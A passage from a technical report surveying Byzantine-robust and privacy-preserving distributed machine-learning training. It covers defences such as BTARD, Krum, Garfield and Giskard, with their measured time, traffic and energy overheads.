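Gorbunov and colleagues first trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, seven of them Byzantine. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked together. The honest workers usually banned all seven within 150 steps, as expected from the table above. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough for training to recover from every attack except *A Little Is Enough*, which required two. Without an attack, strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by 0.6 percentage points compared with all-reduce, and weak clipping made almost no difference.

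Sixteen cloud machines, each with one NVIDIA T4 GPU, then trained ALBERT-large on Wikipedia text for two to three days. This language model reuses the same parameters in every layer, so it has unusually small gradients for its depth. With no attackers, the loss was at most 1.3 per cent higher than with all-reduce. When seven machines attacked, the loss rose sharply in some runs, but the model recovered in much less time than it had originally needed to reach the same point.

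In a larger test with 64 machines, 31 of them Byzantine, and four validators per step, the honest machines banned all the attackers within 100 to 150 steps. Training returned to its original course after about 150 steps. This test covered two attacks, with one run each. The language-model tests left out *A Little Is Enough*, the hardest attack in the image tests, because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce in each step to coordinate it.

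The measured overhead of clipping on a CPU was under 3 per cent of the step time without an attack and under 4 per cent during one. Ten passes took about 0.6 seconds and twenty took about 0.9 seconds, out of a step of 28.6 seconds. On a GPU, each took less than a tenth of a second. The percentages are low partly because the step was slow, with 24 seconds spent on communication.

These figures also leave out the validators' work. One validator among 16 workers uses 6 per cent of the gradient calculations, and two use 12.5 per cent, so the total for ALBERT was closer to 8 or 10 per cent. In the running example, one validator per step would take 5 per cent of the gradient work. Ten clipping passes over each worker's 4 GB of slices would add about 0.03 seconds on a modern GPU, or 1 to 2 per cent of a 2.1-second round. This overhead is far less than DRACO's ninefold work, but the attackers do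 some damage to the model before they are removed.

### New identities

Banning an attacker works only if they can't return under a new name. A company knows which machines it owns, but an open project can't stop someone from registering a hundred times (a Sybil attack).

Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making each new identity do substantial computation before it can influence training. Randomly chosen workers check a newcomer's gradients, and training uses its gradients only once it has passed a set number of checks. With 20 workers, a fifth of them Byzantine, one check per step and ten passes required, a newcomer needs 250 steps on average to qualify. An attacker can't save work by dividing one GPU between two identities, because an identity that calculates its gradients correctly only half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten checks.

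The rule ties influence to computing power, so it fails against an attacker who controls about half of the total. An attacker can also rejoin after every ban by doing another 250 steps of honest work. Gorbunov and colleagues present the rule as a heuristic, without a convergence guarantee.

### Private data

A validator needs the same examples as the worker it checks, so spot checks are hard to use with private data, such as a hospital's patient records. Methods that replicate work, including DRACO, DETOX, ByzShield and Aspis, have the same problem because several workers need the same examples.

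Even if the hospital shared its records, recalculation would show only that the gradient matches them, not that they are genuine. BTARD avoids this problem by using the public seed to choose each worker's examples from a common dataset, so a worker can't substitute its own. However, if someone has already poisoned the common dataset, the checks won't detect it.

### GPUs that give slightly different results

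Honest workers may get different results from the same calculation because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can depend on the chip, the software version and even the timing within a single run.

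The differences are usually tiny, but they completely change a hash. An honest validator could then accuse an honest worker, and the group would ban one of them. Gorbunov and colleagues used identical GPUs in their ALBERT runs, which makes it easier to get matching results. Volunteers with different hardware would all have to run software that fixes the order of every operation.

The alternative is to accept small differences between gradients. In their tests, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure that honest workers returned exactly the same gradients, but they suggest that a server could otherwise group nearly equal gradients and choose the largest group. This works when the server has the full gradients. BTARD's validators have only hashes of most of the checked gradient and can't tell from hashes whether two gradients are nearly equal, so they would need to fetch gradients or compare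 some other summary.

A tolerance also lets attackers alter their gradients slightly without being detected. If the server accepts differences of up to 0.1 per cent of a gradient's length, four attackers among twenty workers can shift the average by 0.02 per cent of that length in every round. Whether this matters depends on how large the shift is relative to the true gradient, which may be much shorter than the noisy gradients that workers compute.

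Covenant-72B, the language model trained by open participation, does not require matching results because its validator tests whether an update lowers the loss. Any update that does so passes the test, even if the worker did not calculate it as instructed.

Data centres meet these conditions most easily, since the machines are often identical, share the training data and can't change their identities. But the machines' faults may be intermittent. Suppose a GPU produces a wrong gradient once in 1,000 steps and the operator checks each machine in one step out of 20. On average, the fault goes unnoticed for 20,000 steps, and 20 wrong gradients enter the model before a check exposes it.

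## The added cost of keeping gradients private

A robust rule compares the workers' gradients with one another, so someone has to see them. But a gradient can reveal the data behind it. Attackers have reconstructed training examples from gradients, and they can also test whether a particular person's record was in the data (a membership inference attack). A hospital that never shares its records may still leak them through its gradients. Work on this problem usually assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can, sometimes with help from Byzantine workers.

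### Robustness or privacy alone is cheap

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023) argue in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* that no system can be robust, private and efficient at once against worst-case attackers. They compare how long one aggregation takes in a system with nine workers.

| What the server computes | Parameters | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of readable gradients | 1.25 million | 0.00005 |
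| Median of readable gradients | 1.25 million | 0.0002 |
| Average of encrypted gradients | 1.25 million | 1.1 |
| Median or trimmed mean of encrypted gradients | 713,000 | Over 120 |

Over 300 rounds, encrypted averaging adds five and a half minutes, and an encrypted median adds at least ten hours. The two timings come from different systems, so their ratio is only approximate.

Workers can avoid encryption by adding random noise to their gradients, but that reduces accuracy. A theorem shows that this loss occurs, while the long computing times for encryption are measured results that better methods could shorten.

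Many real systems give up robustness for privacy. Google's keyboard, for example, trains with noise and a protocol that reveals only sums of updates to the server. Allouah and colleagues cite an attack on a keyboard model in which two malicious phones, fewer than one in 10,000, planted a trigger that worked 94 per cent of the time.

### Hiding data behind noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect what the server sees. Take two datasets that differ in one example, and any set O of possible messages. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

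P(messages in O, first dataset) ≤ e^ε · P(messages in O, second dataset) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from the tiny allowance δ.

If the workers don't trust the server, each must add noise before sending anything. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, give a sufficient standard deviation for each parameter:

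σ = 2C√(2T ln(1/δ)) / (mε)

where C is the greatest length a gradient can have, T is the number of rounds and m is the number of examples per worker. With C = 1, 1,000 rounds, 10,000 examples, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 0.03. That seems small, but over a million parameters the noise has a length of about 30, thirty times that of the longest possible gradient.

Averaging twenty workers' gradients reduces the length of the noise to about 7. When every worker is honest, a median's error from this kind of noise is at most about a quarter larger. But as shown earlier, four Byzantine workers in twenty can shift the median by about 0.3 standard deviations in every parameter. Here that is 0.009 per parameter, or a length of 9 over a million parameters, and unlike the noise, this shift doesn't cancel over many rounds.

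### The error when training is both robust and private

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that the error of any method that is both robust and private in this way must, in the worst case, be at least of the order of

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the last is the cost of robustness alone, with G measuring how much the workers' data differs. The middle term appears only when a method has to provide both.

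Running more rounds can't remove the two privacy terms, because averaging over T rounds divides the noise by √T, but the formula for σ requires √T times as much noise in each round. More data reduces both terms, and doubling the examples per worker divides them by four.

With the best aggregation rules, the middle term is negligible when the model has many more parameters than there are attackers. One such rule, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), compares every group of n − f gradients and averages the group whose greatest variance in any direction is smallest. This works well with privacy noise because the noise spreads evenly over all directions, while a harmful attack has to concentrate on a few.

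For the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, the middle term of the known upper bound has an extra factor of d, which makes it f times the first term. With four attackers, the two privacy terms together could be five times as large as the first term, which is due to privacy alone. With 200 attackers among 1,000 workers, they could be about 200 times as large.

SMEA's computing time grows exponentially with f and as the cube of d, and its original tests used only seven workers and 69 parameters. But both kinds of growth are manageable with twenty workers, because SMEA searches the same 4,845 groups as minimum-diameter averaging and can use a 20-by-20 table of dot products instead of the covariance matrix. A later rule, CAF, replaces the search with a form of iterative filtering that requires f but not the variance of the honest gradients.

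The first term remains even with an efficient rule, and it grows with the size of the model. Experiments that combine local noise with robust rules have mostly used very small models and simple image datasets.

### More noise can reduce generalisation error

Boudou and colleagues studied how privacy noise affects generalisation error, the gap between training loss and loss on new data. When there is little noise, adding more widens the gap, because it spreads out the honest gradients and can make Byzantine ones harder to distinguish from them. Beyond a certain level, adding more noise narrows the gap.

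In the worst attack, the attackers first try to find out whether a particular example is in an honest worker's data, then send different gradients depending on the answer. Enough noise prevents them from finding out, so they can no longer make the model depend strongly on that example.

In experiments with seven participants, one of them Byzantine, the gap rose and then fell on artificial data and handwritten digits. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 photographs but harder to interpret.

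This result is only a limited exception to the three-way conflict. A model that has learned almost nothing because of the noise can have a very small gap and still be useless, because its loss is high on both kinds of data. Boudou and colleagues say that practical privacy budgets usually fall in the low-noise range, where more privacy widens the gap.

### Why addition is cheap and comparison is expensive

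The other approach is to compute with gradients that nobody can read. In secret sharing, a worker splits each number into random-looking parts. To share the number 7, it might send 1,234 to one server and −1,227 to another. A second worker shares 5 as 300 and −295. Each server adds the parts it receives, which gives 1,534 and −1,522. Adding these totals gives the servers the sum, 12, but neither of the original numbers.

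Multiplication takes more work because the product (a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) contains a₁b₂ and a₂b₁, each with factors on different servers. The servers can calculate these terms using random numbers prepared in advance, called Beaver triples, but they have to exchange masked values for every multiplication.

Comparing two numbers is harder still, because no short formula of sums and products shows which is larger. General methods compare them bit by bit, and a median needs many such comparisons for every parameter. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers, has the same difficulty.

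*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) avoids secret comparisons by using rules based on distances. Two servers calculate the squared distances between gradients using only subtraction and multiplication. One server then reads the distances and runs Krum on them, which gives exactly the same result as running Krum without privacy. That server learns how similar the workers' gradients are, but not the gradients themselves. The privacy guarantee requires that the two servers never collude.

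Each worker's upload at most doubles, but the servers exchange far more. In the algorithm as written, each server sends two masked vectors to the other for every pair of workers. In the running example, that is 190 pairs × 2 vectors × 4 GB = 1,520 GB in each direction, which takes about two minutes at 100 gigabits per second. He et al. found only a moderate overhead, but they tested five workers (ten pairs) and a model with 1.2 million parameters.

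### PRoVeFL

*PRoVeFL* uses two or more servers and keeps updates private if at least one server is honest. Participants encrypt their updates so that decrypting anything requires all the servers. They also multiply every value by the same secret random number, r, which changes each round. To compare two values x and y, the servers subtract the encrypted values and decrypt only r(x − y), which has the same sign as x − y if r is positive, so they can sort the values without reading them. But multiplying by r hides less than full encryption would, because the ratios between the differences stay the same.

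The table gives the traffic in gigabytes for two servers and a model with only 100,000 parameters. The norm check limits only the length of each update. FLTrust weights updates by their similarity to an update that the servers calculate from trusted data.

| Participants | Norm check | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
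| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

Two hundred unencrypted updates of this size take up 0.08 GB, so private Krum needs over 300 times as much traffic. The Krum figure for 200 participants may be too low. Doubling the participants should roughly quadruple the number of pairs and the traffic, as it did between 50 and 100 participants. That would give about 52 GB for 200. The trimmed mean's traffic grows more slowly because the servers use a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that avoids checking every pair.

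The norm check needs more traffic than the table shows. In a test of a similar check, each participant uploaded about 10 MB, so 200 participants sent about 2 GB. The table's figure of 0.005 GB evidently leaves out these uploads. With them included, Krum needs about 14 times as much traffic as the norm check, rather than 5,000 times. The norm check also gives much weaker protection against small, repeated shifts.

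A simple size check with 200 participants and 500,000 parameters took each PRoVeFL server 3.5 seconds, compared with 31 seconds for the earlier system ELSA and 458 seconds for Prio, another earlier system. These speed-ups don't extend to Krum, whose delays the paper calls prohibitive in large deployments.

### Giskard

Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, find the median by counting, without a server. Suppose four honest participants hold 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, a fifth is Byzantine, and the search starts with the range from −2 to 2. Everyone first reports whether their value is at most 0. Only the Byzantine participant says yes, so the median is above 0. Everyone then reports whether their value is at most 1. Four say yes, so the median is between 0 and 1. Each question halves the range, and the search closes in on 1.0.

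The participants make the comparisons on their own unencrypted data, so the secret part of the computation is mostly addition. Small committees, arranged in a tree, add up the answers and check that each is 0 or 1. A Byzantine participant can therefore change a count by at most one. The protocol tolerates Byzantine participants as long as they make up less than a quarter of the total.

Touat and colleagues used a cost model to estimate traffic when a tenth of the participants are Byzantine. The busiest participant would send and receive 392 GB in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. At 1 gigabit per second, this would take about 50 minutes in the smaller network and 4.4 hours in the larger one. The busiest participant's traffic therefore grows about fivefold when the network grows a thousandfold, compared with about 570-fold if a single committee does all the work.

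But these figures are for the median of a single number, found in ten steps. The traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so even a small neural network would need an impractical amount. Most of the traffic in the larger network comes from generating privacy noise jointly. If 20% of a million participants are Byzantine, the committees have to be much larger and the figure rises to 3.09 petabytes.

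Giskard adds the noise to the counts, so the noise doesn't spread the honest gradients apart. In simulations that left out the secure computation, a model was trained on handwritten characters by 11,850 participants, 24 per cent of whom were Byzantine. When the attackers reversed their gradients, accuracy stayed near 91 per cent at every privacy level. That was about 56 percentage points higher than with local noise at ε = 10, but only 3 points higher at ε = 100. Under a subtler attack at ε = 100, Giskard reached 63.1 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for local noise with CAF and 10 per cent for local noise with the median.

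The counts also need many participants to outweigh the noise. For a million parameters, 1,000 rounds and ε = 10, the paper's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of nearly 60,000 participants in every count.

### Assumptions that reduce the cost

If the workers trust the server, it can read their gradients, apply any robust rule and add noise only to the result. The privacy term then falls from d/(ε²nm²) to d/(ε²n²m²), which is twenty times smaller in the running example. A company training on its own data in its own data centre may not need to hide gradients from its server.

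*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) replaces trust in the server with a secret random seed shared by each pair of workers. One worker in the pair adds noise generated from the seed and the other subtracts it. Suppose workers A, B and C all have the gradient 1. A adds 5 and B subtracts it, B adds 4 and C subtracts it, and C adds 2 and A subtracts it. A then sends 1 + 5 − 2 = 4, B sends 1 − 5 + 4 = 0, and C sends 1 + 2 − 4 = −1. The noise cancels in the average, which is still 1, but not in the median, which is now 0.

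CafCor combines noise that each pair of workers shares, which cancels when the gradients are added, with a smaller amount of independent noise, worker momentum and the CAF aggregation rule. Each pair must agree on a seed once, before training starts, so 20 workers need 190 seeds. If Byzantine workers give their seeds to the server, the noise that honest workers share with one another still protects them. When few workers are Byzantine, accuracy is close to that with a trusted server and much better than with fully independent noise. However, if the rule discards a worker, the noise that worker shared with the others no longer cancels. The experiments covered only handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

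Using two servers that don't collude and have some test data of their own can also reduce the computing time. Allouah and colleagues cite one such system that trained a 270,000-parameter model on 100 workers in about 100 seconds. When a fifth of the workers were Byzantine, its accuracy was at most 3 per cent lower than that of ordinary federated averaging.

They also suggest assuming that Byzantine workers misbehave only in some rounds, so that the server can use encrypted averaging in the others. If one round in ten needed the encrypted median, the average time per round would fall from about 120 seconds to 13. The server would still need to recognise the bad rounds, since averaging gives no protection against Byzantine workers.

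## Slowdown and energy use measured in complete systems

The overhead of a complete system is hard to predict from its parts. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, built four robust training systems between 2018 and 2020 and measured the overhead that the protection added. The papers share some authors, and at least three of the systems ran on the same research platform, Grid5000, so the results are not fully independent.

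### AggregaThor: one trusted server

AggregaThor adds robust aggregation to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. It uses a single server that everyone must trust. In *AGGREGATHOR* (2019), Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out that a robust rule alone would not protect a TensorFlow cluster, because TensorFlow let any machine run code on any other. A Byzantine worker could overwrite the model's parameters without sending a gradient. They changed TensorFlow so that the server ignores such commands.

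Damaskinos and colleagues then trained an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using 19 workers and settings that tolerate up to four Byzantine ones. Each machine had two eight-core processors and a 10-gigabit-per-second network link. With no attacks, ordinary TensorFlow took 189 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy. Multi-Krum took 19 per cent longer and Bulyan 43 per cent longer. They describe Multi-Krum's protection as weak and Bulyan's as strong. Weak protection guarantees that training converges, though attackers may influence which model it converges to. Strong protection also limits the error in each parameter.

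Part of the slowdown was unrelated to robustness, since plain averaging was also 7 per cent slower in AggregaThor than in ordinary TensorFlow. Dividing the slowdown factor by 1.07 removes this part.

| Rule | Extra time compared with TensorFlow | Extra time compared with averaging in AggregaThor | Share of running time spent on aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 19 per cent | 11 per cent | 27 per cent |
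| Bulyan | 43 per cent | 34 per cent | 52 per cent |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the others. If aggregation takes 52 per cent of the time, a step lasts about twice as long as it would without aggregation, yet Bulyan was only 43 per cent slower overall. This could be because ordinary TensorFlow also spends a good deal of time on aggregation, or because Bulyan needed fewer steps to get halfway. Aggregation takes a large share of the time partly because the model is small and its gradients are quick to calculate. With ResNet-50, which has about 24 million parameters, gradient calculation took up more of each step, and both rules scaled better with additional workers.

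Half of the final accuracy is also an early point at which to compare training times, and the comparison could miss a method's failure to reach full accuracy later. Training with the median made as much progress per update as averaging when each worker used a batch of 250 examples, but with a batch of 20 it never reached the accuracy of ordinary TensorFlow.

Throughput can be even more misleading. AggregaThor processed more gradients per second when it was set to tolerate more Byzantine workers, because Bulyan then selects fewer gradients and Multi-Krum adds up fewer distances. But the rules also average fewer gradients, so each update is noisier. When the number of tolerated workers rose from one to four, Multi-Krum progressed slightly more slowly towards a given accuracy, even though its throughput increased.

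In one test, robustness saved time. Ordinary network software resends lost packets and slows down when many go missing. AggregaThor can use a faster protocol that doesn't resend them, because the robust rule handles a damaged gradient like a Byzantine one. With 10 per cent of packets dropped, AggregaThor reached 30 per cent accuracy more than six times faster than TensorFlow. However, it was set to tolerate eight Byzantine workers, and up to eight workers used the unreliable links. If all eight links deliver damaged gradients, AggregaThor has no tolerance left for an attacker. Damaskinos and colleagues say a 10 per cent loss is high for a data centre, though realistic over longer distances.

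### ByzSGD: replicated servers

A Byzantine server can write anything into the model, whatever rule it claims to apply. State machine replication would solve this, but the copies of the server would have to agree on the order of every update, and each update can be hundreds of megabytes or more. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, proposed a looser form of replication called ByzSGD, in which the servers' models may differ slightly:

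1. Every server sends its model to every worker.
2. Each worker takes the coordinate-wise median of the first models to arrive, calculates a gradient and sends it to every server.
3. Each server combines the first gradients to arrive by minimum-diameter averaging and updates its own model.
4. At regular intervals (every 333 steps in the tests), the servers exchange models, and each takes the median.

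The median in the last step pulls the honest servers' models back together. Servers and workers never wait for every message, because a machine that hasn't replied could be honest but slow, or Byzantine and silent. ByzSGD therefore needs at least 3f + 1 workers to tolerate f Byzantine workers, and at least 3s + 2 servers to tolerate s Byzantine servers.

Tolerating one bad server therefore takes five servers. In the running example, each worker would download up to five models and send its gradient five times, so it would transfer 20 GB in each direction instead of 4 GB. Total traffic would rise from 160 GB to 800 GB per round. Each server's link would still carry 80 GB each way, so the delay depends on how much traffic the rest of the network can handle.

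If there is a known limit on delays, each worker can download less by fetching only one server's model, which it compares with its own estimate of the update. It rejects the model if the distance is too large, or if its gradient has changed more than is plausible for such a small step. This version of ByzSGD achieved up to 70 per cent higher throughput than the general one, and without an attack the workers wrongly rejected at most 1 per cent of models. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) describes a very similar pair of checks in a system called LiuBei.

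El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested ByzSGD on up to 20 workers and six servers without GPUs. With a network of 1.76 million parameters and no attackers, TensorFlow reached 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 268 seconds. The slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32 per cent longer, and robust training reduced final accuracy by around 5 per cent.

The throughput overhead varied much more, from 24 to 176 per cent with the checks and from 28 to 220 per cent without them. An overhead of 220 per cent means each update takes 3.2 times as long. The 32 per cent figure comes from a small network, but the evaluation included networks of up to 63 million parameters, and the delay in reaching a given accuracy would probably be longer for larger models.

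Despite this overhead, the proven protection doesn't always apply, because the proof requires the noise in honest gradients to be small compared with the true gradient. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that, in their setup, a batch of 128 was large enough to meet this condition with one Byzantine worker, but even 256 was too small with five. Multi-Krum's stricter condition failed at every batch size they tried. When eight workers used the *A Little Is Enough* attack, accuracy fell to about 40 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without an attack.

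### Kardam: late gradients

AggregaThor's server waits for all its workers, so one slow worker delays the rest. In asynchronous training, the server instead updates the model whenever a gradient arrives. The model may have changed several times since the worker downloaded it, which makes the gradient stale. Most robust rules need gradients calculated from the same parameters, so they can't be applied directly. *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) introduces Kardam, which evaluates each gradient on its own.

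Kardam's main filter divides the change in a worker's gradient by the change in the model, so a gradient that changes by 0.2 while the model moves by 0.1 has a ratio of 2. The server sets a limit that all but f of the workers' recent ratios stay under, and rejects any gradient whose ratio exceeds it. A worker that suddenly reverses and enlarges its gradient produces a very high ratio.

A second filter stops a fast Byzantine worker from flooding the server. It ensures that no group of f workers has sent more than f of the last 2f + 1 accepted gradients. Finally, the server gives stale gradients less weight. One weighting in the tests multiplies a gradient that is τ updates old by e^(−0.2τ), so a gradient 12 updates old has a weight of 0.09.

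These checks take little more computation than the update itself, but they slow training because the server discards some honest gradients. With no attackers, the main filter accepts (n − f)/n of all gradients. If f Byzantine workers keep their ratios low, it accepts only (n − 2f)/(n − f) of the honest ones. In the running example, these shares are 80 and 75 per cent.

Damaskinos and colleagues tested Kardam with ten workers and simulated delays averaging 12 updates. They set it to tolerate three Byzantine workers, although none of the ten were Byzantine. Kardam discarded 19.6 or 27.9 per cent of the gradients, depending on the weighting, so workers calculated an average of 1.24 or 1.39 gradients for each one accepted. The filters did not increase the number of updates needed for training, but the researchers did not report how long training took.

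Later results were less favourable. In *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020), Kardam was the slowest of the methods compared. It also failed to converge when three workers sent reversed gradients, because it discarded honest gradients about as often as Byzantine ones. In the original test, it had caught every reversed gradient. *Zeno++* (2019) adds that Kardam keeps a record for each worker, so it works only if a Byzantine worker can't impersonate another worker.

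Kardam's guarantee holds when up to a third of the workers are Byzantine, but in asynchronous training a worker's influence also depends on its speed. If one worker in ten is Byzantine and sends gradients five times as often as the others, it supplies 5 out of every 14 updates, or 36 per cent. For this reason, *Weight for Robustness* (2025) limits the share of Byzantine updates instead of the share of Byzantine workers. *dSTAR* (2024) warns that gradients computed from outdated parameters can lead to a worse model, and filtering can't prevent this loss of quality.

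### Garfield: four arrangements compared

Garfield supports TensorFlow and PyTorch, and can train models with a single trusted server, with replicated servers or peer to peer. Guerraoui and colleagues could therefore compare these arrangements using largely the same software.

Guerraoui and colleagues first timed the aggregation rules alone on a consumer GPU, an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti. With gradients of ten million numbers, averaging took about 8 milliseconds for up to 15 workers. Multi-Krum, Bulyan and minimum-diameter averaging took longer, and their times grew with the square of the number of workers. The median took almost the same time as averaging because the researchers wrote their own version, which avoided the slowness of the PyTorch median used in the Multi-Bulyan tests. Ordinary selection algorithms branch constantly, which GPUs handle badly, so they built theirs from a step that sorts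 three numbers without branching.

In the full tests, Guerraoui and colleagues compared four arrangements with an unprotected system. They used 18 workers and six servers for the CPU tests, and ten workers and three servers for the GPU tests. They assumed that three workers and one server might be Byzantine, but ran the tests without any attacks. The models ranged from a digit classifier with 80,000 parameters to VGG, an image network with 129 million. The table shows how much longer an update took in each arrangement than in the unprotected system.

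| Arrangement | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-tolerant: replicated servers that average | 83–537 per cent | 7–286 per cent |
| One trusted server with a robust rule | 69–492 per cent | 5–219 per cent |
| Replicated servers with robust rules | 88–544 per cent | 14–292 per cent |
| Peer-to-peer with robust rules | 161–1,135 per cent | 24–429 per cent |

The smallest overhead is 5 per cent. The largest, 1,135 per cent, means that each update took about twelve times as long.

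With the small CifarNet classifier, all of Garfield's arrangements reached almost the same accuracy as the unprotected system. The accuracy loss of up to 10 per cent mentioned earlier occurred with ResNet-50. Guerraoui and colleagues attribute it to the robust rules and, in some cases, to servers whose models had drifted apart. The loss was greatest in peer-to-peer training without synchronised rounds, where machines combine outdated gradients and models.

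In tests of the protection, one Byzantine worker and one Byzantine server sent either random values or reversed values multiplied by 100. The replicated robust system still learned, but the unprotected and crash-tolerant systems did not.

### Why the overhead ranges from 5 per cent to twelvefold

Network traffic explains much of the range. Guerraoui and colleagues broke down the time for ResNet-50 on CPUs and found that calculating the gradients took about 1.6 seconds in every arrangement. Communication accounted for more than 75 per cent of the overhead and aggregation for less than 11 per cent. Sending eighteen gradients of 90 MB each, or 1.6 GB in total, to a server over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take 1.3 seconds, and sending the parameters back would take another 1.3 seconds.

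Overhead increased with model size only up to a point. For larger models, communication took up most of the time in every system. Communication time grows in proportion to model size with or without protection, so the ratio between the systems' times stayed roughly constant.

The CPU and GPU tests differed in several ways. The CPU tests used more machines, which increased traffic, and robust rules run more slowly on CPUs. Most of the CPU tests also used TensorFlow, where Garfield has to convert each gradient or model into a separate message format before sending it. The PyTorch version used on GPUs can send the data directly and can start combining one layer's gradients while others are still arriving.

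Peer-to-peer training had the highest overhead because every machine sends its gradient, and then its model, to every other machine. In the running example, each exchange involves 20 × 19 = 380 messages of 4 GB, so the two exchanges move 3,040 GB per round, compared with 160 GB for a parameter server. Measured peer-to-peer communication time grew with the square of the number of machines, and throughput did not improve as machines were added. The slowdown in the other arrangements stayed nearly constant as the number of workers grew.

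Tolerating more Byzantine workers barely changed throughput, because the number of messages stayed the same. Tolerating Byzantine servers requires extra servers, which adds traffic. In a test on CPUs, Guerraoui and colleagues reported a 33 per cent overhead for tolerating one faulty server. Elsewhere they report a 53 per cent overhead for protecting the servers as well as the workers.

Some of the overhead seems to come from the software rather than from robustness. A single server with a robust rule exchanges the same messages as a parameter server that averages, yet on CPUs its updates took 69 to 492 per cent longer. Aggregation takes too little of the total time to explain this. The most likely cause is that Garfield replaces TensorFlow's highly optimised communication system with its own. But the replacement also provides some of the protection, because the original system let Byzantine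 machines run code on honest ones. A faster implementation could reduce the overhead without weakening the aggregation rule.

### Choosing a fair baseline

Replicated servers with robust rules took 0.1 to 22 per cent longer per update than the crash-tolerant system on GPUs, and 1 to 42 per cent longer on CPUs. Both systems replicate the server and use the same communication software, so this comparison comes closest to isolating the time added by tolerating wrong values as well as crashes. The 22 per cent overhead given at the start of this report is the top of the GPU range.

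The comparison still understates the slowdown from Byzantine protection, because the crash-tolerant system is itself slowed by sending every gradient to several servers. Many training jobs instead save their parameters periodically and restart from the last saved copy after a crash, which needs far less traffic. Replicated robust servers would look much slower compared with such a system.

The system with a single trusted server has no spare, so training stops if that server fails. Its speed advantage over the crash-tolerant system therefore doesn't show that Byzantine protection slows training less than crash tolerance does. A better baseline is the same software with plain averaging. Of these tests, only AggregaThor's allow that comparison, and they show slowdowns of 11 per cent for Multi-Krum and 34 per cent for Bulyan.

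None of these baselines uses all-reduce, the fastest unprotected method for a modern data centre. In the running example, a round with a central server takes nearly seven times as long as one with all-reduce, even before any robust rule runs. Having each worker aggregate one slice avoids that delay.

Garfield's hardware is now several generations old, and more recent studies measure different things. In the 2026 test of FL-OA, described earlier, Krum lengthened a complete round of federated learning by 1.5 per cent. In *PRoVeFL*, also from 2026, Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust all kept accuracy near 90 per cent, with only a small loss when 40 per cent of participants were hostile. The paper also gives computing times for the three rules on encrypted updates from models with 62,000 to 818,000 parameters, but these times include encryption, so they can't be used to update Garfield's figures.

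### An energy account

The researchers behind these four systems measured time, throughput or discarded gradients, but not electricity. The energy cost has to be estimated from the parts of a round:

energy = P_busy · t_busy + P_wait · t_wait + e · B

Here P_busy and P_wait are a machine's power in watts while it calculates and while it waits, t_busy and t_wait are the times it spends on each, B is the number of bits sent and e is the energy needed to send one bit. In a data centre, cooling and power delivery multiply the total by a factor that Savazzi, Rampa and colleagues (2022), in *An Energy and Carbon Footprint Analysis of Distributed and Federated Learning*, put at between 1.1 and 1.8. The factor is the same for protected and unprotected training in the same building, so it doesn't affect the percentage increase.

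Suppose a processor draws 600 watts while calculating and 200 watts while waiting. A round with 10 seconds of calculation uses 6,000 joules. If a robust rule makes the processor wait another 3 seconds, the round takes 30 per cent longer but uses 6,600 joules, only 10 per cent more. If the processor spends those 3 seconds repeating calculations, the round uses 7,800 joules, 30 per cent more.

The table applies the same wattages to the running example. It leaves out the energy for sending data, which would be similar in all four cases because the total traffic is between 152 and 160 GB.

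| Method | Calculating | Waiting | Length of round | Energy per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce with averaging | 1.5 s | 0.6 s | 2.1 s | 1,020 J |
| Robust rule, each worker aggregating one slice | 1.5 s | 0.6 s | 2.1 s | About 1,020 J |
| Robust rule on a central server | 1.5 s | 12.8 s | 14.3 s | 3,460 J |
| Central server, every gradient calculated nine times | 13.5 s | 12.8 s | 26.3 s | 10,660 J |

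Moving from all-reduce to a central server makes a round take 6.8 times as long but use only 3.4 times as much energy. Repeating every gradient nine times makes a round take only 1.8 times as long as it does with a robust rule on the same central server, but use 3.1 times as much energy, because the extra calculation doesn't replace any of the waiting. The slower the network, the more a comparison of times understates the extra energy used by repeated work.

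Workers can also use more energy while waiting for aggregation than the server uses to perform it. In the running example, a slow server takes 0.57 seconds to run Krum. During that time, twenty waiting workers use about 2,300 joules, while the server uses about 340, even at 600 watts.

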